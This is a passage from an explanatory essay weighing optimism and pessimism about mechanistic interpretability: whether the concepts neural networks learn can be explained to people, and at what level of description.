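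Particular cases provide some evidence that people can understand the concepts networks learn. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning unfamiliar concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. Researchers also used discrete logarithms to explain the networks trained on modular multiplication.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for pessimism by comparing AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over another. The commentary suggests that a model with terabytes of weights probably can't be reduced to a paragraph, and that if it could, the model itself could probably have been far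 smaller.

An explanation can be useful even if it is much longer than a paragraph. A 100-word entry for each of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons would come to 46 million words, which a person could read in about 3,000 hours. No one could hold all of that in mind, but people could look up the entries relevant to a question, as they do with an encyclopedia. The entries would still need to explain how the neurons interact. A large network can also implement a short procedure, as the modular addition transformer does with its 512 neurons. But some of what a language model learns has no short description. No rule generates the names of capital cities, so a complete account would have to list them.

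The commentary recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, as a meteorologist studies pressure systems. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) likewise holds that using low-level components as the variables of an explanation is working at the wrong level, which leads to overdetermination. It describes an alternative from physics that groups all histories with the same expected future. The resulting description is the smallest one that loses no predictive power. But if it covers only outputs, two networks that always behave alike will have the same description, however differently they work inside.

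The most serious part of the pessimistic case concerns exceptions. According to the commentary, much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often where risks arise. In the compact proofs for small transformers, relying more on the short explanation likewise weakened the guarantee. Weak explanatory optimism is compatible with such exceptions, since it is only the claim that people could understand most of the important behaviour. That could be enough for someone who wants to know how a model generally works, but a safety auditor would also need to know about the remaining behaviour.
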